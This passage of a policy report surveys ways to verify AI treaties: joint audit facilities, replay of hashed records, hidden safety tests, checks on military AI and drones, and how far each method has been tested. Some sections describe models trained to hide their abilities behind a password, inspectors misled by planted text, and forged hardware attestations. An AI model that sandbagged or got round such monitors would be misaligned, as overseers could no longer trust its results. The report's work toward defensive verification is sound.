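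| What the Verifier relies on | The host country and the joint guards | Its own chips and staff, on a rival's territory | The chip maker and the third party |
| If the host state seizes it | The host may get both sides' secrets | The Prover may get the Verifier's tests | The host gets encrypted files and machines it can try to break into |

Foreign guards could protect such a site as they protect an embassy, but they could not stop a determined host state from taking it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory, without asking the other. Neither side would lose much at a site that only runs tests, because the Prover still has its weights at home and the Verifier still has its questions. However, a Prover could also use a wipe to escape an audit that was going badly, so an agreement would need to treat a wipe during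 an audit as a refusal to be inspected, unless someone was actually attacking the site.

A state would lose much more from a seizure if the facility did more than run tests. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could gradually move ordinary AI work to neutral sites as well. A state that left the agreement would then lose the chips it had placed abroad, which would give it a reason to stay. Harack and colleagues also describe a double lock, in which hardware encrypts a newly trained model with one key from each side until the model passes its tests. If the agreement collapsed before then, the Prover might never be able to open the model it had paid to train.

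The best location depends on whose secrets are more sensitive. If the Verifier uses fairly ordinary tests on a military model, the Prover has more to lose, and its own site is the natural place. If the Verifier's tests are secret, a neutral country becomes more attractive. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a third party trusted by all the major powers is extremely hard to find. A host for a neutral data centre is easier to find because it does not have to be trusted with everything, but both sides still have to believe that it will not seize the facility by force.

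Cutting the facility off from all networks would protect it from remote attack but also stop cameras and sensors from reporting to the two governments. The governments would then have to rely on the people inside to notice tampering. Harack and colleagues point out that a connected site avoids this problem, provided the two sides agree exactly which signals may leave.

### One audit, step by step

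Cankaya's design, still a working draft, shows how the two sides could run an audit without a computer that both trust. Suppose the Verifier has received a month of hashes from the Prover's site and picked 3,200 of them at random.

1. **The challenge enters.** The Verifier sends its chosen hashes along an optical fibre that works in one direction only. The Verifier's end has a laser but no receiver, and the facility's end has a receiver but no laser. The Prover uses splitters to check that no light travels the other way.
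2. **The secret records enter.** The Prover supplies the matching requests and answers, together with the weights and settings needed to repeat the work. The equipment hashes the records again. If a hash doesn't match, the Prover has supplied the wrong data.
3. **Each side repeats the computation.** Each side has its own simple controller and a set of ordinary AI chips. The controller gives the AI chips the request but withholds the recorded answer. Chips that the Prover had rigged could otherwise return the recorded answer without calculating anything.
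4. **The controllers compare results.** Each controller checks the new answer against the recorded one and writes a short report in a fixed format. The two reports have to be identical.
5. **Only the agreed report leaves.** It passes through a Prover-controlled timing device and splitters like those on the gateway's output. The device also turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes any message hidden in the light itself.

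The controller is separate from the AI chips because complicated machines are hard to secure. AI chips and their software are too complex for either government to be sure they are secure, even when its own companies made them. A controller that only compares bits and checks signatures can be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that its logic is correct.

Withholding the answer works only if the Prover cannot hide it in the request, for example in a field that the model ignores. The two sides would have to make the request format strict enough to prevent this.

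If a record fails verification, the two sides need a way to find out why without revealing everything. Baker and colleagues list increasingly intrusive steps for doing this. The Verifier could ask for an explanation, then take a larger sample from the suspicious part of the site, then ask the facility for more detailed results. Next, the Prover's own employees could examine the material, and as a last resort the Verifier's staff could read the code. In an emergency, the Verifier could demand that the chips stop running during the investigation, although this would be expensive for an innocent Prover.

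### Two chips instead of one

A single computer for both sides would raise the same doubts as the nuclear information barriers, and examining its chip would not settle them. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that the change would be very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

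Petrie and colleagues still prefer a single device, the sealed FlexHEG. Cankaya instead applies the gateway's principle that each side trusts only its own processors. If the Verifier's machine puts a stolen secret in its report, the report does not match the one from the Prover's machine and is not released. If the Prover's machine passes a false record, the Verifier's machine gives a different result. Each side therefore relies only on its own controller and the simple optical parts working properly.

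Under this arrangement, either side can block a result, but neither can forge one. A Prover that expects to fail could make its machine malfunction, and a Verifier could do the same to create an excuse for a more intrusive inspection.

Faults can also carry information, because the Verifier's machine has read the secrets and could be programmed to fail on purpose. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as a leak of one bit. The leak could be much larger if the Verifier learns which checks failed. Ten faults can fall among 3,200 checks in about 2⁹⁵ ways, so their positions could carry about 95 bits. At one audit a month, that could leak the 200-character method from the earlier table in about 17 months. If the facility reported only the number of faults, from zero to ten, the leak would fall below four bits a month.

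The Prover also has to consider what secrets remain in the Verifier's machine after the audit. Limits on the report won't protect the weights if someone later carries out a memory chip containing them. The safest rule is that no device that has held readable secrets leaves the facility in working order.

Using two machines adds little security if both have the same flaw. Their chips and software should therefore come from different suppliers and have as little in common as possible. But the machines also have to produce identical reports, which is difficult when they do the same arithmetic slightly differently.

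### Getting the same numbers twice

Computers round numbers to save space, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds very long lists of numbers, and different chips split those lists up differently. The resulting difference is usually tiny, but when two possible next words have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

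Baker and colleagues identify six reasons why a replay might not match, and a remedy for each. Some concern batches, the groups of requests that a server processes together for speed.

| Why the replay differs | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software picks among likely words at random | Record the starting value (seed) of the random numbers |
| The model handles a request differently depending on the rest of the batch | Replay the whole batch |
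| The chips add numbers in a different order | Fix the order, or use whole numbers |
| A total becomes too large for the number format | Let it wrap around, as a clock does after twelve |
| The two machines follow different rounding rules | Agree on one rule |
| The hardware makes an error | Repeat the calculation |

Hardware errors should seldom matter. Baker and colleagues cite two rates, the higher of which is 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. At that rate, the 144 million chip-hours in a month at the running site would contain about four errors, and a sample of 3,200 records would almost never include one. But the two studies date from 2011 and 2015, so an agreement should measure the rate on current chips.

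Ribeiro Alves and colleagues get exact matches by fixing everything that could affect the arithmetic, including the chip type, its software version and the order of additions. A checker then only has to see whether two files are identical, and one honest checker is enough to expose a false answer. This works well for a company that can choose its hardware, but it is more awkward between rivals because the Verifier may have to use the same type of chip as the Prover, possibly made by one of the Prover's own companies.

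Cankaya argues that different hardware can reproduce the result if the Prover records how the original chips ordered their additions. During inference, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the Prover would log the batch size or save the whole batch. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover could also convert its software to run on the Verifier's chips. Imitating the Prover's chips entirely in software would be a last resort, since one of their interviewees estimated the overhead at about 10,000 times.

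Exact replay can slow the Prover's normal work because the fastest programs for AI chips often add numbers in whatever order they become available. The measurements given earlier suggest a modest slowdown for inference and for training small models, but perhaps a larger one when developers split layers across chips. Still, repeatable training is possible on a large scale. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully repeatable infrastructure.

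The audit needs little computing. If each record has 1,000 tokens and shared its batch with 99 others, checking 3,200 records means replaying 320,000 records. Cankaya and colleagues assumed about 2,000 tokens per second from each chip in their storage estimate. At that speed, each side would need 44 chip-hours, or 37 minutes on a rack of 72 chips. A facility of a few racks could therefore check a site with 200,000 chips, provided it had enough memory for the model.

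### Hidden tests against hidden models

Replaying a record shows which model produced it, but not whether that model is safe. To judge safety, the Verifier has to run tests, and it wants to hide the questions so that the Prover cannot train the model to pass them. The Prover worries that hidden questions could be used to study or copy its model. If the answers left the facility, a test of 10,000 questions might be enough to distill the model.

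Harack and colleagues propose making the testing equipment and software as public as possible and keeping only the test content secret. Both sides would review the visible code before it ran, the answers would stay inside the facility, and the Prover could refuse any test it distrusted. This protects the weights well, but a single result can still reveal a secret if the Verifier chooses the question cleverly. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that secretly checks whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The Verifier would learn from a yes-or-no result whether its own vehicles were hidden from the model.

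A program could check the tests, but somebody would then have to check that program. Harack and colleagues offer several partial remedies for this regress. Neutral experts could read the questions, or the facility could replace some of them with public questions on the declared subject and see whether the results changed sharply. The Verifier could also commit to its questions before the Prover revealed a program to look for unrelated ones. The Verifier then couldn't adapt its questions to the program, but the Prover would need a new program for the next test. Harack and colleagues say that a robust solution is beyond the scope of their report.

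These remedies seem strong enough for the test in the running case, if the scoring is simple. Suppose the Verifier hides ten camouflage questions in a test of 1,000 questions about weapons. A neutral expert who reads 50 at random has only a 40 per cent chance of seeing any. But if public scoring software gives every question equal weight, the ten can change the score by only one percentage point, so they could decide a pass-or-fail result only if the model was already that close to the pass mark. The agreement would also have to limit repeat tests, as with any yes-or-no result. A short test with complicated secret scoring would be much harder to make safe.

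Hiding the Verifier's questions from the Prover is harder in Cankaya's design, because the Prover controls the building and the Prover's machine must hold the questions to repeat every computation. The Verifier would need as much control over what leaves the Prover's machine as the Prover has over what leaves the Verifier's. The two sides could arrange this more easily in a neutral country. Alternatively, the Verifier could reveal the questions after the Prover had committed to its model, with the same drawbacks as in a zero-knowledge proof of a test score.

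Even secret test questions may not expose a model that its developer has trained to hide its abilities. Harack and colleagues describe a model that performs poorly unless the request contains a password known only to the Prover. They doubt that even skilled people with full access would reliably catch it. One possible check is to train small models on known data with the Prover's secret method, use them to estimate how capable the large model should be, and see whether its score is suspiciously low. Petrie and colleagues call the general problem very difficult and unsolved.

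The rule in the running case gives the Verifier another chance to detect the model's hidden capabilities. If the Prover deployed the model widely and many users needed the password, the password would appear in the site's records, and a random sample would include answers that show those capabilities. The facility would notice this only if it examined the content of the sampled answers as well as replaying them. The sample would probably miss rare use by a few people.

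### AI systems as inspectors

A fixed program can compare numbers, but it may not detect weapons research in a conversation or a hidden trick in training code. Harack and colleagues would let human assessors into the facility when automatic tests left serious doubt. The assessors would give one yes-or-no answer per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. Since nobody can erase their memories, they might have to promise not to work for any state or leading AI company for some years. For the most sensitive secrets, they might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

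An AI system could read far more than a person and report only its conclusion, and the two sides could then erase its memory of the material. Unlike a fixed program, it could also exercise much of a human inspector's judgment, such as by following up something odd with a new test.

The two sides would first have to agree on which AI system to use as the inspector. The Prover would fear that a secret model from the Verifier was searching for its methods, and the Verifier would fear that a model from the Prover had learned to overlook violations. Both could examine an open-weight model, but the Prover could then use its own copy to test ways of hiding a violation until one worked. The Prover also controls much of what the inspector reads, so it could plant misleading text.

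Running the inspector on both sides' machines would solve only part of this. With exact replay, both machines should reach the same conclusion, which would show that nobody had tampered with either run, but not that the conclusion was right. If each side brought a different AI inspector, the two might disagree on the very cases the fixed program could not settle.

False alarms would also be a problem. Cankaya expects automatic checks to screen millions of pieces of work a day, and an AI inspector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise 1,000 false alarms per million checks. Sending them all to human assessors would expose many of the secrets the inspector was meant to protect.

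Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear when AI systems would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Capability is a weaker objection now, because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving quickly on well-specified tasks. Searching code for a known kind of violation is a fairly well-specified task, but deciding whether an unfamiliar research project breaks a treaty is not.

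The evidence on reliability is less encouraging. METR's reassurance about misalignment rested mainly on the limited abilities of Anthropic's models. That reason for trust would be weaker for an AI treaty inspector, which would have to be capable enough to catch a state's best attempt at deception. METR also did not test how well a model judges evidence supplied by a hostile government. For now, AI inspectors seem better suited to flagging records for closer review than to deciding alone that a state has broken an agreement.

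## Checking rules on military AI without revealing military uses

The methods described so far keep the contents of a computation secret. An armed force may also need to hide that a computation happened, when it happened or how large it was. The arrival of hashes can reveal all of these facts.

How a model is used is therefore harder to hide than its weights. In the running case, leaking the weights through a one-megabit-per-second channel would take 93 days, but a single bit is enough to reveal that something unusual is happening tonight.

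### Hiding when and how much a military computes

Suppose a headquarters normally sends a model 1,000 requests an hour, and 20,000 an hour during an operation. If the model runs at its own site and the Verifier receives a hash for every hundred requests, the jump in hashes reveals the operation. In a shared data centre that handles ten million requests an hour, the extra requests would raise traffic by about 0.2 per cent, too little to notice. Shared sites hide military activity well, as long as the hashes don't show which customer each record belongs to.

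At its own site, the headquarters could send filler requests to keep the total at 20,000 every hour. Filler is ordinary work that replays correctly, so it would not weaken the checks. It would also keep the site's electricity use steady. But in normal times 95 per cent of the site's work would be filler, and the military would have to pay for it.

Sending the hashes in daily or weekly bundles would take fewer resources. Harack and colleagues suggest this for weapons that log their own activity, because a separate stream of hashes from each active drone would reveal how many were flying. A Merkle tree can reduce a bundle to one hash. The Prover hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. That hash commits the Prover to every record without showing how many there are. To reveal one record later, the Prover supplies it with the few other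 hashes that the Verifier needs to recompute that single hash. The number of these other hashes roughly indicates the tree's size, so the Prover would have to pad every tree to the same size with empty records.

Many military records become less sensitive with time, so an agreement could also delay opening them. The hashes would stop the Prover from rewriting the records in the meantime. However, with a 90-day delay, the Prover could run an untested model for three months before any check of the records could reveal it.

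### Exempting or capping military computing

Leaving military sites out of the agreement would need no new technology and would probably make the agreement easier to sign, but it would also give the Prover an obvious place to break the rules. At an exempt site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, a training run could reach the 10²⁴ operations in the draft agreement described earlier in about 28 hours at full speed. The exempt models might also be the ones the rival feared most.

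An exemption is even harder to enforce in a shared data centre. In the running example, the intelligence service might rent 5,000 chips one month and 20,000 the next. The Verifier could not tell whether the service needed more chips or the Prover was using the service's name to hide something else.

A cap on the number of uninspected chips would limit the damage. For example, each state might be allowed to keep 2,000. If these were H100s, they could run about 150 copies of the one-terabyte model, enough for many military tasks but a small fraction of what the 200,000-chip site could offer the public. But the same 2,000 chips could also reach 10²⁴ training operations in about six days at full speed. To prevent that for a year, the cap would have to be about 32 chips, too few to be of much use to a military. Caps therefore work much better for limits on deployment than for limits on training.

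The cap would also have to fall over time. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then in two years 2,000 chips will be able to do what takes 16,000 today. An agreement would have to set the cap in operations per second as well, because newer chips are faster.

The Verifier could check the cap without visiting the secret sites. It would count all the chips the other state had made or bought, subtract those at inspected sites, and see whether the remainder was within the cap. But this requires a very accurate count. If the state had two million chips, a 1 per cent error would be 20,000 chips, ten times the cap.

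Harack and colleagues recommend research on data centres built into containers, which inspectors could examine before the military moved them to undisclosed locations. The Verifier would then know which chips the military had, but not where they were. It would still need a signal if someone later opened a container, and that signal must not reveal the container's location.

### Checks that report only violations

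A military could instead accept automated checks at its classified sites. Harack and colleagues want such checks to show that a military is following the rules without revealing anything else to the Verifier, even where the computing takes place. In the running case, equipment at the site could compare the hashes of all loaded models with a list of approved hashes and report whether they were all on the list.

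The equipment should send a report of the same length at the same time every day, even when nothing is wrong. If it sent a message only after a violation, the Verifier could not tell whether silence meant compliance or a cut cable.

False alarms are a more serious problem. At a civilian site, an alarm can lead to a larger sample and eventually to people reading the records. A military would resist both steps at a classified site, whether it had cheated or merely had other secrets in the same records. The two governments could then have no way to settle the accusation.

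An agreement could also let the equipment block forbidden computations, but a false alarm might then disable a system that soldiers depend on. Civilian satellite-navigation receivers already shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. Harack and colleagues point out that militaries might not tolerate a similar restriction on the chips in their own weapons.

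### Inspecting part of a drone

Weapons that carry their own AI chips are harder to check than data centres because they move, often operate out of contact and rarely come near an inspector. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed inspecting only the parts of a weapon relevant to the rule. His report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, works through the example of a military drone that must not use force without a human decision.

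The states first agree which parts of the drone carry out that decision. The system that releases the weapons becomes a "verification zone", which inspectors may examine. Because the drone's designers know this in advance, they keep their most secret technology out of it. The rest of the drone, such as its fuel management and operating system, can stay closed in "quarantine zones". Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI, so they don't have to look inside them.

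Engineers then place a checkpoint between the zones, and every instruction to the weapon system must pass through it. The checkpoint might let a navigation AI send the coordinates of a target but reject an order to fire unless it came from a human operator. If a connection isn't needed, the engineers can leave out its wires.

During the visit, the inspector reads the weapon system's code to see whether it contains AI, then traces where the system's instructions can come from. The drone passes if an order to fire can come only from a person, through parts that have been inspected. If an order could come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails, because the inspector cannot rule out that AI controls the weapon. The inspector could also record a hash of the approved software so that inspectors on later visits can check whether anybody has changed it.

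This approach would expose far less than a full inspection, but Mittelsteadt expects that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way. States would probably have to introduce the zones gradually as they designed new weapons. He also warns that openness increases the risk of cyberattack. An inspector who has read the checkpoint's code knows how the drone recognises a genuine order to fire, and that knowledge could help an enemy forge one.

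The closed operating system is another weakness because it would normally control the memory of every program on its processor. It could alter a checkpoint that ran there or forge the operator's order. The checkpoint would therefore need its own processor, which the inspector would also have to examine.

Harack and colleagues note that a drone that had passed every inspection could still receive its order to fire from an automated system on the ground, which may be far away. The inspector would therefore have to examine the control station as well. Depending on a control station still limits a drone somewhat, because an enemy can jam its radio link, although some drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable.

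For a quicker check, Mittelsteadt suggests looking for AI chips in the weapon system. He recommends this only as a first step, because a small drone may be able to run AI on an ordinary processor.

### Why rules on weapons are so hard to verify

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expect rules on data-centre computations to become verifiable with the same effort. Their report considers four things a state might try to prove about a weapon.

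| What the Prover would show | How it could do so | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot control certain functions, such as firing | A neutral inspector examines the design and the finished weapons | The inspector learns unrelated secrets |
| The weapon cannot operate with full autonomy | The Prover shows that its processor, memory or power supply is too weak | These details also reveal how well the weapon performs |
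| The weapon contains an approved model | Both sides watch the model being loaded and check its fingerprint later | Nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware |
| The military used the weapon lawfully | The military keeps logs for later analysis at a neutral site | Legal rules are hard to turn into a program, and human reviewers would learn about operations |

The rating is low mainly because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. From the size of a drone's battery, for example, an enemy could learn something about the drone's computing power and range. Tools that could check a design without revealing it are possible in theory, but Harack and colleagues regard them as speculative.

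Software updates make the problem worse, because a military could load a different model the day after an inspection. Banning updates would leave it with outdated weapons. Harack and colleagues suggest that each weapon could encrypt its model with a key that exists only inside it, then produce a fingerprint of the result. Inspectors could compare fingerprints on later visits, and perhaps even check the wreckage of a weapon that was shot down, without being able to read the model. They think the hardware might take several years to develop and are very unsure that it would work.

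These ratings reflect the researchers' judgement, and the researchers chose to focus on weapons as the most sensitive kind of AI device. A weapon's model may come from a data centre, where the two sides could test it before it is installed. They would then have the harder task of showing that the weapon contained the tested model and that nobody had replaced it since.

### Human control of military decisions

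Most states in current international discussions favour doing their own checks, which reveal very little to other states. The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 does not seem to go further. A Reuters report published by bdnews24 quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In the same interview, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which is a much broader rule. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

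To check such a rule, the two states would have to agree which actions count as major and what a person must do to be "involved". Mittelsteadt's checkpoint could show that a drone fires only on an order signed with an officer's key, but not that the officer had time to think or had any information except what an AI system supplied. It would also miss AI that only recommends targets, since that can run in a data centre far from any weapon.

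The war in Iran shows how hard it can be to establish what a military AI system did. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Reuters' *Trump casts doubt on US striking Iran school on war's first day* (2026) reports that more than 175 children and teachers died and that the strike was probably American, which Trump has questioned. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used an AI platform running Anthropic's model Claude to strike 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike. He added that the use had not violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

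A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Officers may have reviewed many targets at once or prepared them long before, so this pace does not show that they were careless. But if a rule requires only final human approval, an officer could accept every recommendation without examining it, and checking for signed orders would not reveal this.

Amodei's answer suggests that even the company that supplies a model may not see what a military does with it. He may also have known more than he could say, or others at Anthropic may have known more than he did. In any of these cases, a Verifier could not depend on the supplier to declare military uses and would have to get the evidence from the military's own machines.

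If those machines had hashed their records at the time, a jointly secured facility could open the records years later. It might establish whether an AI system had recommended the school as a target and what the person who approved the strike had seen. Harack and colleagues think checks made even years later could deter some misuse, but they are unsure whether states would accept the exposure. A government that disputed responsibility for a strike would have even more reason to refuse.

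## How far each method has been shown to work

A claim that one of these checks "works at scale" can mean any of five things: it can handle a model as large as the leading ones; it can cover every chip at a site like the one in the running case; it can do so at a cost developers would accept; it has withstood a strong adversary, which in an international agreement means a state that owns the machines; or parties that distrust each other have used it and accepted the result.

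Running a method at large scale with little overhead does little to show that it would resist an adversary or satisfy a distrustful rival. Suppose a cloud company uses confidential computing to run a trillion-parameter model on 200,000 chips. For a year, every server attests correctly, and the protection reduces the site's output by 3 per cent. A state then installs the same equipment in its own building, extracts the signing keys from some servers, and signs false attestations while those servers run an undeclared model. Its records for the year look just like the cloud company's, so clean records cannot show that the equipment resists attack. Even if the state never extracted a key, its rival could not learn that from the records and might reject them.

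In the table below, "deployed" means the method is in regular use on AI systems under conditions close to those of the test. "Prototype" means somebody has tried a working version under easier conditions. "Design only" means researchers have described how to meet the test but nobody has built the equipment. "Untested" means a working version exists but nobody has published a trial of this kind.

| Method | Size of model | Number of chips | Added cost | Strength of adversary | Use between parties that distrust each other |
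|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Deployed | Untested | Prototype | Untested | Prototype |
| Hashed records | Prototype | Design only | Prototype | Design only | Design only |
| Confidential computing | Deployed | Prototype | Deployed | Design only | Prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototype | Design only | Prototype | Untested | Untested |
| Jointly secured facilities | Design only | Design only | Design only | Design only | Design only |

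These ratings are judgements and cover only AI, though managed access has a much longer record in chemical plants. Confidential computing is rated "prototype" for number of chips because the largest unit it protects as a whole is a rack of 72 chips. It is rated "design only" for adversaries because researchers with physical access have broken the products on sale, and sturdier versions have been designed but not built. In the last column, "prototype" refers to trials between companies and outside reviewers who were on good terms, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic.

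The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) helps explain why no method does well on every measure. Protected hardware is fast but requires trusting its manufacturer, while cryptographic proofs avoid that dependence but require much more computation. Having several providers repeat the work is safe if at least one is honest, but nobody can check the result alone.

Some proposed agreements include methods that are not yet ready. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, seven of which would use on-site inspectors, whom MIRI says states could send almost immediately. Four of the eight include cryptographic proofs of training, which nobody has produced for a complete run of a large model. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

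### Testing a company's model without seeing it

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried a test in which neither side would see the other's material. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, its software for working with data that stays hidden. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the two organisations ran the test on a protected H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for their secrets, and they left the model's architecture visible.

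The trial was mainly about procedure. Everyone joined one call, and the process took 28 minutes. The computers took 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the result, and people spent the rest of the time writing the test code and agreeing to run it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed its central aim, because neither organisation had entrusted a real secret to the system.

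*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that two outside organisations tested Google DeepMind's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, an independent institute for AI auditing, used questions on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied these from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

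Both tests ran on protected hardware in Google's cloud, and AVERI's used a single H100. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up but gives no scores, so the pilot demonstrated only that the procedure can work with a real product. The model was fairly small. Its uncompressed weights apparently fitted into the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a twelfth of the terabyte in the running case. The researchers name clusters of many machines as the next step.

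Their design also lets each side keep parts of its code secret. Each side submits its program with the sensitive parts blacked out. A tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the machine. The other side can then approve the program without reading all of it. This partly answers Gloria Z's question about auditing software that must stay private. The check shows that the hidden code cannot leak the test questions, but not that the code runs the model honestly.

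The pilot could not fully use this method because Google's software relied on too many functions of its own. AVERI went ahead even though it was told that it could not inspect some of the code. Outsiders also could not rebuild the protected machine's operating system exactly to confirm its hash. The protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not conspire against the user. Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, and its services signed and checked the attestations. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google.

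AVERI could reasonably accept those terms from a partner that had volunteered for the test, but a Verifier facing a rival state could not. The Prover would object too, because AVERI's staff scored the model's answers themselves, which meant the answers left the protected machine. A rival that received enough of them could use them for distillation. The pilot also did not set out to show that the tested model was the one Google served to the public.

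OpenMined's software has passed a similar trial with training data. EleutherAI, a research group, used it to let outsiders study a language model's unpublished training dataset without revealing the data to them. The two organisations cared more about demonstrating the method than about the study's findings.

### Exercises between governments

Governments have tested AI models together, but the best-documented exercise involved no secrets. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, according to NIST. Anyone can download that model, and the institutes used public benchmarks of mathematics, reading and general knowledge.

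The institutes wanted to learn how to run tests jointly. Their experts met every week and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long the answers could be. Rival states would need to record these choices too, since two honest laboratories with different settings can get different scores. NIST has also agreed to use OpenMined's software to develop tests that protect both the developer's model and the tester's data.

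No rival governments have announced a trial of any of the five methods on an AI system. Two states could run a first trial without real secrets. Each would bring an open-weight model and invented records to a shared room, and their engineers would try to agree on the equipment and the result. This would not test resistance to theft, but it would provide a first entry for the table's last column.

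### Paying people to break it

Hired attackers do test commercial systems. Before Meta launched its protected AI features in WhatsApp, an audit found 28 problems. Meta fixed 16 of them fully and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The auditors list physical security among the broader problems that such fixes do not solve.

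NCC Group (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's protected service for AI requests from phones, using ten consultants over 100 person-days. The review covered the overall design, the encrypted channels and Google's own AI chips, but excluded the confidential computing platform built on AMD's processors. A company that already trusts AMD can reasonably leave that platform out, but it may be the most important part for a Verifier.

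Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan that comes closer to what an agreement needs. Over 18 months, the company intends to fit monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100s in total at a government-funded research institute, where the servers will run live workloads. A small security computer will start before each server, check its firmware and sign readings of its power use. A special network card will limit and measure traffic. Another machine will compare these results with the declared jobs and issue a signed receipt.

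The institute will choose the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and the two have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. The attackers will try to replace firmware, fake attestations and power readings, and tamper with the hardware. This kind of testing is rare. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from power, network and chip-activity readings with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the training.

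One of Lucid Computing's targets is to estimate a chip's computing from its power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. If the estimate for every chip at the site in the running case were off by 10 per cent in the same direction, the total error would equal the work of 20,000 chips. Lucid says that its system will not be "treaty-grade" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

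The same plan quotes a status report by Amodo, an engineering firm. The underlying algorithms have advanced a good deal, but the report grades the security of the machines that re-run workloads, the safe installation of network taps and the physical security of sites as "not on track". Attack testing of re-execution has not started.

The other hardware is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic-hashing gateway has run only as a software simulation. They list tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among the proposed solutions. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which sets out a fuller system of taps and replay, asks readers to find flaws in the design before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

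### A standard ahead of its proof

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers who send secret weights to machines they do not own. A state that sent its model to a neutral data centre would be in the same position. Under the standard, a program called the key broker releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation meets the developer's conditions (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The developer can later withdraw access, but that would not recover a copy already taken.

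The public demonstration uses no protected hardware. The broker and the machine it is supposed to check run inside one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. A suite of 91 checks also uses made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of AI chips. Passing it shows that the rules in the code work as written, but not that a real machine would keep the weights secret.

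OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on protected AMD and Intel servers, and that two independent builds of the software were identical across 5,948 files. These results would be useful, but neither shows whether the system can withstand an attacker. Pogorelec points out that a signature can be valid even if an attacker has already extracted the key used to make it, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved that problem. Publishing a standard early is sensible because other engineers can then find its faults, but the 91 passes are not evidence that a government could safely send its weights abroad.

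### Have the time and cost estimates held up?

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated that verification would take a few years of serious effort. One route would require special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a jointly secured facility. Seventeen months later, the hardware is at the stage of designs and small planned trials, and nobody has announced a facility. The estimate could still be right, because the serious effort it assumes has hardly begun.

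Baker and colleagues listed what engineers would have to develop, including taps, small trusted clusters and tamper-proof enclosures, and called for funding, pilots and attack testing, but gave no date. Of these three, pilots have made the most progress. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a grant of $10.9 million over two years for testing leading models in protected hardware. That is less than half what Cankaya and colleagues expect a single site with 100,000 chips to spend on hard drives to store a year of traffic records.

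On-chip monitoring has already taken longer than the most optimistic forecast. A 2024 estimate put its development time at 18 months or more, and in April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms without a working prototype. The estimate assumed that leading chip firms would do the work, so it mainly reflects what they could do rather than what they have chosen to do.

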